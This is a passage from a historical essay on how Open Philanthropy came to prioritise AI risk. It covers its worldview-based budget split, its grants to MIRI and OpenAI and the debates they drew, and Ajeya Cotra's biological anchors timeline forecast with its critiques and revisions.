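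This result depends on the worldviews being fairly close in value. Under the same assumptions, putting everything into the best worldview is the better choice once it is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky acknowledged that a worldview that was better by orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Some people thought the far future was better by that much, and that it was the best focus even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be wrong. Karnofsky disagreed. Given his uncertainty, including about expected-value calculations themselves, he tended to place the plausible worldviews "in the same ballpark". He connected this judgment with cluster thinking, and it works much like the cap on the stakes.

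He gave other reasons for spreading the money. People with different values, negotiating before they knew which of them would be rich, might agree that whoever became rich should support everyone's most important causes. He also expected that Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk would more likely than not have no impact, and a funder that backed only work that would probably fail might never have a success from which to judge its methods.

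In January 2018 Open Philanthropy translated this approach into a rough division of its money. The staff described three main worldviews. The "long-termist" one judges grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects. The other two consider a shorter period and differ over whether to count animals. Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for long-termist work and about 10% for straightforward charity, which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. He also wanted at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research.

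Karnofsky listed AI as one possible use of the long-termist money, along with biosecurity, international peace, better decision-making by governments and support for effective altruism. AI did not get a percentage of its own. Tuna and Moskovitz had the final say.

### How much depended on the long-run future

GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014) had introduced the idea that most of the people a donor can help have not been born yet. By January 2018, Karnofsky gave this idea much more weight. He saw a chance of well over 10% that civilisation, if it survived the next few hundred years, would become extremely large, overwhelmingly good and much harder to destroy. He also saw a chance of well over 10% that he would eventually value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as highly as a count of the lives saved today would suggest.

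But Karnofsky's own intuition was still that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway is far more important than making it likelier that many happy people come into existence. In *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead*, he told Beckstead that he would have to accept some fixed exchange rate between creating lives and saving them before he could believe that all the value lay in colonising the stars. Without such a rate, he thought, caring about the far future might favour broad improvements such as the Against Malaria Foundation's work.

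If Karnofsky had multiplied a 10% chance by a trillion, the result would have outweighed every other cause. He rejected that method because he feared it would put nearly all the money behind long-termism, but he still gave the long-termist worldview more than an equal share. One reason was that it had the most value at stake. The other was a thought experiment in which the worldviews are people making a deal before they know how dangerous the world is. They might agree to give long-termists more money if the risks turned out to be unexpectedly high. Karnofsky thought that his views on transformative AI, if correct, would make the present an unusually good time to influence the long-run future, so he applied the deal in the long-termists' favour.

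The importance of the long-run future therefore helped make a large long-termist budget available for AI, and beliefs about AI helped justify the budget's size. The 2016 case for prioritizing AI relied on the long-run future much less openly. Karnofsky's May post mentioned permanent damage but did not explicitly appeal to the number of people who might live later.

### The case that one argument did most of the work

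Karnofsky attributed most of the cause's importance to the possibility of transformative AI. His estimate of when it might arrive also reduced his main doubt about tractability, and in 2018 he again cited his views on transformative AI, this time as a reason to favour long-termist giving. Someone who rejected the estimate would have to lower their opinion of the cause on all three counts. The cause's neglectedness did not depend on the estimate, but a cause can be neglected because it isn't worth funding.

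Karnofsky had also become more receptive to arguments of this type. Around 2007 he was suspicious of *Astronomical Waste*, a short essay in which Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk is of overriding importance because the future could be so large. In his September 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled that friends he tried such arguments on found them crazy but hard to refute. By 2016 he thought that a simple, logical argument with surprising conclusions deserved serious attention unless someone found a flaw in it, though he still wanted to investigate before acting.

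In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky later said that his colleagues were "making very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" on the basis of one hypothesis about the importance of the present century. Open Philanthropy did part of its search for objections to the underlying views after allocating these resources. One of its major priorities for 2019 was to start a "worldview investigations" function, which would document the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes and invite more criticism of them.

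Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who supported work on AI risk, thought the classic arguments for that work had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers people were committing to it. In the institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he noted that people other than Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written little about accidents that could threaten humanity's existence. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, he argued that a long-termist needs leverage, meaning a chance to influence a lasting outcome that could go either way. AI could transform the world without giving a donor that chance. This is a strong objection to making AI a high priority just because the stakes are high, and Karnofsky's only answer to it was the tractability test, which he considered the weakest part of his case.

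The best reply is that AI risk could matter a great deal to people already alive. In the 2018 update, Karnofsky wrote that the benefits to the current generation alone could justify a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 1% chance of killing all 7 billion people if it arrives. The expected number of deaths is then 7 million. If $100 million of grants reduced the danger by one-hundredth, they would prevent 70,000 expected deaths. If each person would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that would cost about $36 per year of life. GiveWell's 2016 estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation was about $100 per year of life.

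On these numbers, AI risk does better than one of the best charities in global health, even without counting future generations. But if the chance of arrival is 1%, or the grants reduce the danger by only one-thousandth, the cost rises to about $357 and malaria nets do better. The case based on people alive today is therefore good enough to make AI risk a serious candidate, but it depends heavily on guesses that nobody could check. Counting a vast future population makes the cause look much better even on pessimistic guesses, which is why the long-run future mattered much more to the size of the later budget than to the choice of AI as a focus area.

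## 2016 and 2017: the grants to MIRI and OpenAI

After Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, it still had to decide which groups to fund. It had chosen the cause on evidence about how much was at stake, when transformative AI might arrive and how few people were working on the danger, but a grant also depends on whether a particular group will do useful work. Within a year of choosing the cause, Karnofsky and his staff had to judge two very different organisations. One was MIRI, which he had refused to recommend in 2012, partly because he thought its work would not help. The other was OpenAI, a laboratory trying to build the technology he was worried about.

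### Reviewing MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016). MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant in its history. Open Philanthropy's staff published a long explanation with the grant, much of it about why they had not given more.

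MIRI had made technical research its main work in 2013. Its highly theoretical "Agent Foundations" programme studied how a reliable AI system should reason. Few people outside MIRI were clearly qualified to judge the results, so Open Philanthropy's staff asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. The staff had asked it to favour work by newer employees, because they wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. They also wanted to avoid older papers that might have involved Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had become one of their technical advisors.

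Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty. A computer with enough time can determine whether a very large number is prime, but one with limited time has to guess. Standard probability theory gives it little help, because the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply. The fifth result was about how a system could reason reliably about computations similar or identical to its own.

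Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei reviewed the four results that MIRI had written up, with two reviewers for each. The staff also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and asked the staff to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme and how it might make advanced AI safer. Then the staff and the advisors met for a full day.

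The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisors thought the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also generally doubted that solving the problems the programme worked on would be crucial for reducing the risk.

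MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, good work was nearly as likely as bad work to get a poor review, and the reviews were weak evidence. Christiano's opinion gives the prediction some support, because he had thought about the relevant questions for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. But the prediction is a weaker reason to discount the doubts about whether the programme mattered, because Dewey had examined those at length in many conversations with MIRI's staff.

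The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, which was close to the scenario that had made AI risk urgent for Karnofsky in May. MIRI's main programme was therefore less valuable in light of the same evidence that had made the cause a higher priority.

The review is also evidence that Karnofsky's advisors did not simply approve of whatever their friends were doing. Most of them accepted AI risk as a cause but doubted MIRI's research, even though the staff considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community and conversations with MIRI had helped persuade the staff to investigate AI risk.

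### Why MIRI received the money anyway

The staff considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because they had doubts about the research. They thought someone could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 because it was similar to what they expected to give strong academic researchers and would show that they valued MIRI without fully endorsing it.

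Open Philanthropy's staff gave MIRI a grant mainly because they thought their doubts about its work might be wrong. Few other funders would support such unusual work, so the money could matter a great deal if the work was better than it looked. MIRI was also more pessimistic than most researchers about making AI safe, and the staff wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how the standard approaches might fail. In May 2016 MIRI had begun a second programme, based on machine learning, which the staff thought they might come to rate more highly.

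Other reasons had little to do with future research. Senior people at MIRI had spent a lot of time on the review, and the staff felt they should pay for some of it. The staff and advisors also broadly agreed that MIRI deserved support for having described the alignment problem in depth by 2001, when hardly anyone else was discussing it. Its early start is some evidence of good judgement, and the staff took it as a sign that MIRI might help again in unpredictable ways. But MIRI had helped convince them that the problem was real, so their agreement was not an independent check on its judgement, and was even weaker evidence that its mathematics would solve the problem.

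The staff also thought MIRI had sometimes harmed the cause. It often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and they believed this had made many mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid to be associated with it. If so, MIRI was partly responsible for the silence among experts that Karnofsky had once counted as evidence against its ideas.

### One reviewer and a much larger grant

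In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the first grant and close to the amount the staff had rejected a year earlier. They had planned to reassess MIRI's research in depth after two years, and said they would then need a stronger case for it or impressive results from elsewhere.

The main change was a machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction. The paper, published by October 2016, describes a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone can prove or disprove them. Open Philanthropy (2017) did not name the reviewer, but said that they were interested in AI safety, that the field generally regarded them as outstanding, and that at least one of its close advisors agreed. Its staff had not previously found anyone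 with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research.

The staff also had less reason to worry that a large grant might look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach. In 2016 they had made few other grants in the field, but by late 2017 they had made several more.

The grant therefore depended heavily on one reviewer. The advisors' opinions, taken together, still left the staff sceptical, and the other arguments for MIRI, such as its unusual perspective and its history, had been available in 2016. The staff said that they would not usually make such a large grant to a laboratory because of one review, but they thought this one greatly strengthened the limited claim that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. One well-qualified enthusiast can support a claim like that even if most experts disagree, and a funder looking for rare successes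 doesn't need a consensus.

The same approach makes it easy to be misled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any one outstanding researcher has a 10% chance of loving a piece of work that is a dead end. If ten of them look at it, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will love it. How much the review should have moved the staff therefore depends on how many similar researchers had read the work and been unmoved, and the staff did not report that number. They took the review so seriously partly because of the reviewer's standing in the wider field, but also because an advisor thought highly of the reviewer, so the reviewer was not entirely independent of the advisors.

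According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2019), Open Philanthropy made a further two-year grant of $2,652,500 to MIRI in February 2019. By then it had handed the decision to a committee on support for effective altruism, and its view of the basic arguments for and against MIRI had changed little.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, 60 times the size of its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old and worked mostly on making AI more capable. It had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week.

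Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from anything the money paid for. The staff thought that a few companies and laboratories were trying to build transformative AI, and that these would be essential to making safety research possible and respectable. They gave OpenAI and DeepMind as examples, based largely on the views of their technical advisors. At a New York event in May, Karnofsky explained why the grant went to OpenAI rather than DeepMind (GiveWell, 2017). He said that much of the most exciting AI research was moving into industry, and that he could not make a grant to Google's laboratories, including DeepMind, but OpenAI would take one. He hoped to help change OpenAI's culture so that its researchers would find safety as interesting and prestigious as their other work.

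The case for the grant also relied on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. The staff thought that if it did, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with much more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The short timeline that had counted against MIRI's theoretical research was thus a reason to be close to OpenAI. But it was also a reason to seek influence over any leading laboratory, including a reckless one, so it was not evidence that OpenAI would use the partnership well.

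For that, the staff relied on their opinion of OpenAI's leaders, whose values they considered very close to their own. They had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because they thought some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. But OpenAI had since published statements closer to their view, and they no longer knew of any clear disagreement. The staff visited its office, talked to its leaders, and consulted other organisations and their own advisors. They did not describe any review like the paper-by-paper one they had given MIRI for a much smaller sum. This was partly because they doubted MIRI's research, whereas with OpenAI they wanted to know whether a capable laboratory would listen to them.

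### Would the money speed up a race?

Within weeks the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that the grant was harmful whether or not OpenAI was on the way to superintelligence. If it was, its existence made a race with DeepMind more likely. A lab with a comfortable lead could take time to check its work, but one with a close rival might skip precautions, especially if it thought the rival was careless. By publishing its research, OpenAI would also help less careful groups catch up. If OpenAI wasn't on the way to superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more likely, it would draw money and talent away from groups like MIRI that focused on alignment. It would also take up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety.

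Several people disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that Google Brain and Facebook's laboratory were also serious competitors, so OpenAI had not turned a field with one leader into a two-way race. Another thought that DeepMind's victory at Go had done far more to encourage competition, particularly in Asia. Others expected researchers to take safety more seriously when the concern came from an organisation that was also doing excellent work on AI.

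In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) added that Open Philanthropy had really traded its reputation for the seat. The grant was only about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, so he reasoned that OpenAI must have wanted a public endorsement from a funder known for its concern about AI risk. A commenter replied that pledges are not cash in hand, and that $10 million a year might matter more than it seemed. Hoffman answered that in that case the grant was helping to expand an organisation that increased the danger. His two objections are in tension, because the smaller the grant was compared with OpenAI's other funding, the less it could have done to speed up a race.

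Karnofsky addressed the question at an event in San Francisco that June, in a transcript GiveWell also published (2017). He called the grant "a big risky swing" and said he had concerns. He wanted a say in what OpenAI became, not simply to help it go faster in the direction it was already going. He thought its founders had good intentions and were willing to give up profits for them. He had discussed the pros and cons at length with MIRI and FHI, among others, though he said this didn't automatically make the decision right.

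He also thought it was misleading to picture safety research as racing against research that makes AI more powerful. He expected safety research to become easier as powerful AI got closer, and he doubted the value of ten years of safety work done before any progress in AI. He thought it was more useful for now to build a community of people used to thinking about the problem.

This answers people who wanted to delay AI so that safety research could get ahead. It is a weaker answer to Hoffman, who worried about laboratories racing one another. If the most useful safety research has to wait until powerful AI is close, then the last few years before it arrives matter most, and competing laboratories would be under the most pressure to hurry in those years.

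### Advisors on both sides of the grant

The grant announcement ended by disclosing that Amodei and Christiano, both technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties are a stronger reason for concern than Hoffman's argument about reputation. The staff had relied largely on their advisors to identify the leading laboratories, and two of those advisors worked at the one that received the grant. The staff did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the discussions. They also counted informal relationships between the two organisations as an advantage because these would help them communicate. The relationships may well have helped, but this reasoning made the grant look better the closer the two groups were, when a conflict of interest should count against a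 grant.

The ties do not show that the judgement was wrong. Outsiders could check that OpenAI was among the leading laboratories, and Hoffman himself called it a credible close competitor to DeepMind. The ties don't undermine the 2016 timeline estimate in the same way, because Amodei was still at Google Brain when he contributed to it. The judgement most exposed to bias was that OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values, because outsiders had no good way to check it and friendship could easily have affected it.

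Karnofsky was still defending the purpose of the grant in a 2023 interview, saying that the board seat had allowed Open Philanthropy to help with OpenAI's governance at an important early stage. He acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had been bad for the world because it had advanced AI and generated excitement about it, leaving less time to prepare. By then OpenAI had become one of the most influential AI companies, as the staff had thought it might, which supports their reason for wanting the seat. It is harder to tell whether Karnofsky achieved much with it, because boards do most of their work in private and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without him.

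Some of the staff's reasons for trusting OpenAI did not last. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic. Both events affected whether OpenAI was still the kind of organisation that Open Philanthropy had chosen to support in 2017, though they did not make the alignment problem less real.

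## 2020: the forecast from biological anchors

In September 2020, more than four years after Karnofsky announced the priority, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on his staff, posted a draft of the model that became Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast of AI. It gave people a way to check the estimate behind the 2016 decision. Karnofsky had relied mainly on his advisors' private judgement, but Cotra set out each step of her calculation and shared a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs.

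The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that Open Philanthropy asked for Cotra's report because its decisions moved much of the money in AI safety and it wanted to get them right. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) wrote that the project grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the technical advisors. It then broadened considerably, and she said that the conclusions were her own and that the draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

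Cotra measured computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, over a huge number of examples. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford that many. A transformative model, in her sense, could raise the world's economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

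### How much computing the brain does

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not measure how much computation training one would take. She started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. His report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), used four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what a brain does.

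The most direct method is to count signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 2 signals a second. That makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith also looked at parts of the nervous system, such as the retina, whose functions can be roughly imitated by programs, and scaled up from the computing power those programs use. He calculated a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. His remaining method compared how fast information moves inside brains and computers.

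Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. Both figures assume the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

Karnofsky had given brain comparisons little weight in 2016, partly because the estimates differed by so many factors of ten. Carlsmith explained where the disagreement came from, but his range from counting signals still covers a factor of 10,000. Its upper end depends on which details of a nerve cell matter, a question neuroscientists have not settled. Cotra used 10¹⁵ as her central estimate for the brain. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, because engineers' designs in 2020 were probably cruder than the brain's.

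### Six estimates of the cost of training

It takes far more computing to train such a model than to run it for a second, and Cotra considered six ways to estimate how much more. She called them biological anchors. Three of them assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size that learns in the way existing networks do. For these, she multiplied three quantities:

Training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

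Cotra used existing networks to estimate that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. She tried the formula on a small case, a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. With 3 billion parameters, it would need about 65 billion examples. If each example lasts an hour and the model uses 10¹¹ FLOP per second, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost around $200 million in 2020, and she thought this could explain why nobody had built such a model.

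The three neural network anchors differ in how long each training example must last, which Cotra called the effective horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might not get it for years. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra's case for long horizons started from the fact that people learn new skills from far less experience than AI models do. AlphaStar had trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. She guessed that natural selection had produced the ability to learn from so little experience by testing animals over whole lifetimes, so training an AI to have it might take examples that last months or years.

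But she also saw ways to shorten the wait. People can reward behaviour now that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers might break long decisions into short steps of reasoning, and skills that a model learns on short tasks might carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes.

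| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Within about 1,000 times the computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, examples of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
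| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing that animals' brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Christiano had also found that manufactured things usually cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts.

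For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the first animals with neurons appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She also assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they do 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

Cotra then lowered the probability that a transformative model could be trained very cheaply, because some company would probably have done it already if a run the size of AlphaStar's, which cost about $1 million, were enough. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and helped persuade her to give that anchor a weight of only 5%.

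She chose the weights largely by starting with the anchor that required the most computing and working down. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computing or less would be enough, since AI had already matched some animal abilities with vastly less. For the long-horizon anchor's amount or less, she said about 80%, though she could see how someone might say a third. She wrote that these judgements depended on intuitions that differ from person to person.

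### From a requirement to a year

To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on her model, describes what she assumed:

- **Hardware:** the number of FLOP that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after growing about a millionfold by 2100.
- **Spending:** the budget for the largest training run rises until it reaches 1% of the biggest economy's annual output. For comparison, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.5% of American output for four years.
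- **Algorithms:** the FLOP needed for a given result halve every two to three years, up to a total improvement of between 10 and 100,000 times, depending on the anchor.

The medium-horizon anchor, which had the largest weight, shows how the forecasts combine. The figures below simplify her model by assuming that all three trends continue at the same constant rate.

1. With 2020 methods, the anchor needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
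2. If better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, it falls to 7.5 × 10³³ by 2025.
3. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so it buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. Cotra assumed a largest budget of $1 billion that year, which buys 4 × 10²⁶.
4. The requirement is then about 19 million times too large, a gap of roughly 24 doublings.
5. If prices, spending and algorithms each close one doubling every 2.5 years, together they close 1.2 a year. The run becomes affordable after about 20 years, in 2045.

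The budget by then would be about $256 billion, still less than 1% of American output if the economy grows by 3% a year. The next table changes only how fast algorithms improve.

| Time for better algorithms to halve the required FLOP | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| 3 years (Cotra's slower rate) | 2047 |
| 2.5 years | 2045 |
| 16 months | 2039 |
| About 7.5 months (three times cheaper each year) | 2033 |

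The last row requires algorithms to improve about a millionfold between 2020 and 2033, more than Cotra allowed for any anchor. Someone who accepts the fast rate must therefore also reject her limit on algorithmic progress.

For each year, Cotra estimated the probability under each anchor that the largest affordable training run would meet the compute requirement. She multiplied each probability by the anchor's weight and added the results. In the simplified version, the best-funded developer in 2036 can afford the equivalent of about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is the median requirement under the short-horizon anchor. That anchor therefore contributes about half of its 20% weight, the lifetime anchor contributes most of its 5%, and the others contribute little.

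In the full model, Cotra found about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Alexander's 2022 article gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These dates mark when the training run becomes affordable, and somebody would still have to carry it out. The remaining probability includes the 10% chance Cotra gave to none of the anchors being right, in which case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

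Her 15% was close to Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% by the same year, and it didn't depend on anyone's list of unsolved problems in AI. But it depended almost entirely on the two anchors that required the least compute, which together had a quarter of the weight. Someone who gave the short-horizon anchor no weight would have got well under 10%.

### "The trick that never works"

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known criticism, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, in December 2021. His first example was Hans Moravec, whose brain comparison Karnofsky's staff had looked at in 2016. In 1988 Moravec had projected that computers would match the brain around 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Computing power grew much as he expected, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky thought that brains and AI would use computing in such different ways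 that knowing how much a brain needs would be little help in estimating how much an AI needs. He also noted that Cotra's median forecast was 30 years away, as AI forecasts have often been.

Yudkowsky also expected someone to discover a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, illustrates this with aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. Yudkowsky concluded that AI would probably come sooner than Cotra's median, because if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first.

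Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. In a post on his blog Cold Takes, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he acknowledged most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method very useful for setting limits. Cotra's ceilings illustrate this use. If hardware becomes a million times cheaper, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient and the largest budget reaches about $2 trillion, the biggest training run of 2100 comes within a factor of five of the evolution anchor. If she was right about the ceilings, even a very inefficient way of building transformative AI might be nearly affordable this century.

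Yudkowsky's stronger point was that an upper limit on the computing needed to train AI doesn't show how much earlier AI might arrive. His historical argument, which relies on Moravec's failed forecast, is weaker. Moravec asked when a computer could run something like a brain, but Cotra asked when developers could afford to train one, which takes many orders of magnitude more computing. The failure of Moravec's forecast is evidence that computing power alone doesn't produce intelligence, but Cotra's larger requirement already partly accounts for this.

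In his reply, Karnofsky also called the biological anchors method the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from inputs that relied on trusting other people. He had no comparable input in 2016.

### The weights and the neglected inputs

David Roodman, an economist who advised Open Philanthropy, reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* mainly criticizes her "ecumenical" approach, which gave every anchor some weight and averaged the results. This spread the plausible requirements over more than 20 orders of magnitude. If the anchors were several imperfect measurements of one quantity, a statistician would combine them into an estimate more precise than any of them.

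Cotra's definition of the weights implies that the anchors are rival hypotheses. Each weight is the probability that the true requirement looks roughly as its anchor predicts, and a transformative model can't need both hours-long and years-long examples. Averaging rival hypotheses is reasonable if the weights are reasonable.

Those weights were guesses, and they could greatly affect the forecast. In the simplified calculation, a training run that fits the short-horizon anchor becomes affordable in the mid-2030s, and one that fits the long-horizon anchor in the mid-2050s. The median of the full forecast varies less, because the lower-cost and higher-cost anchors partly offset each other. In his retrospective, Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the one with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

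Other critics thought Cotra had studied the wrong part of the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since if it does, someone will eventually afford even a wasteful method. Alexander replied that any forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra had still worked out when AI would arrive if hers held. But Nostalgebraist also pointed out that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* made a similar complaint in February 2022 about her forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms.

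Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explained why the forecast would be overconfident. Cotra gave the FLOP requirement a wide range of possible values but used single values for the rates at which hardware prices fell and algorithms improved, so the forecast left out the possibility that those rates were badly wrong. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

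### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her dates forward. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the results of the 2020 model had been close to her overall view when she published it. Her new probabilities were these:

| Date | 2020 report | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | under 10% | 15% |
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

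One reason was that Cotra had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She now pictured systems that could automate AI research, which would speed up progress elsewhere. She also thought it more likely that developers could train such systems on short examples. Whether they could had been her biggest uncertainty, and in the simplified calculation, moving from the medium to the short horizon brings the date forward by about ten years. Progress in AI since 2020 had also been surprisingly fast.

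She also listed reasons for expecting a later date, including possible regulation and the massive investment that developers would need. Unlike her other reasons for moving the date earlier, the first, a lower bar, would do so even if nothing new had happened in AI, so part of the change from 2050 to 2040 reflects a different target. The different target also makes the 35% hard to compare directly with Karnofsky's 2016 figure.

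### How the inputs have fared

Cotra's spending forecast looked bold at first. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median answer from participants with strong records on earlier questions put the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 at $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. Alexander wrote in a retrospective that her spending and price forecasts were close to what happened, and called this an impressive achievement.

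Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much less accurate. Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation programs needed to match the 2012 winner of the ImageNet contest. By 2019 the best program needed about 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Commercial software for a standard set of planning problems had improved slightly faster. Cotra chose a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a fixed test but cannot directly measure progress towards a model that nobody has built. She wrote that she had done very little research on this and that some readers would want to adjust the rate upward instead.

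Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year. Alexander thought the ImageNet test had misled her because it was easy. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements there, while many remained for the hardest tasks.

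Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's work at Open Philanthropy. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently developers use it, had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6. *Takeoff speeds update* gives a larger gap for Davidson's model, with growth of about 12 times a year against an assumed 2.5. The exact figures depend on the period and method, but both comparisons show much faster growth than assumed. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

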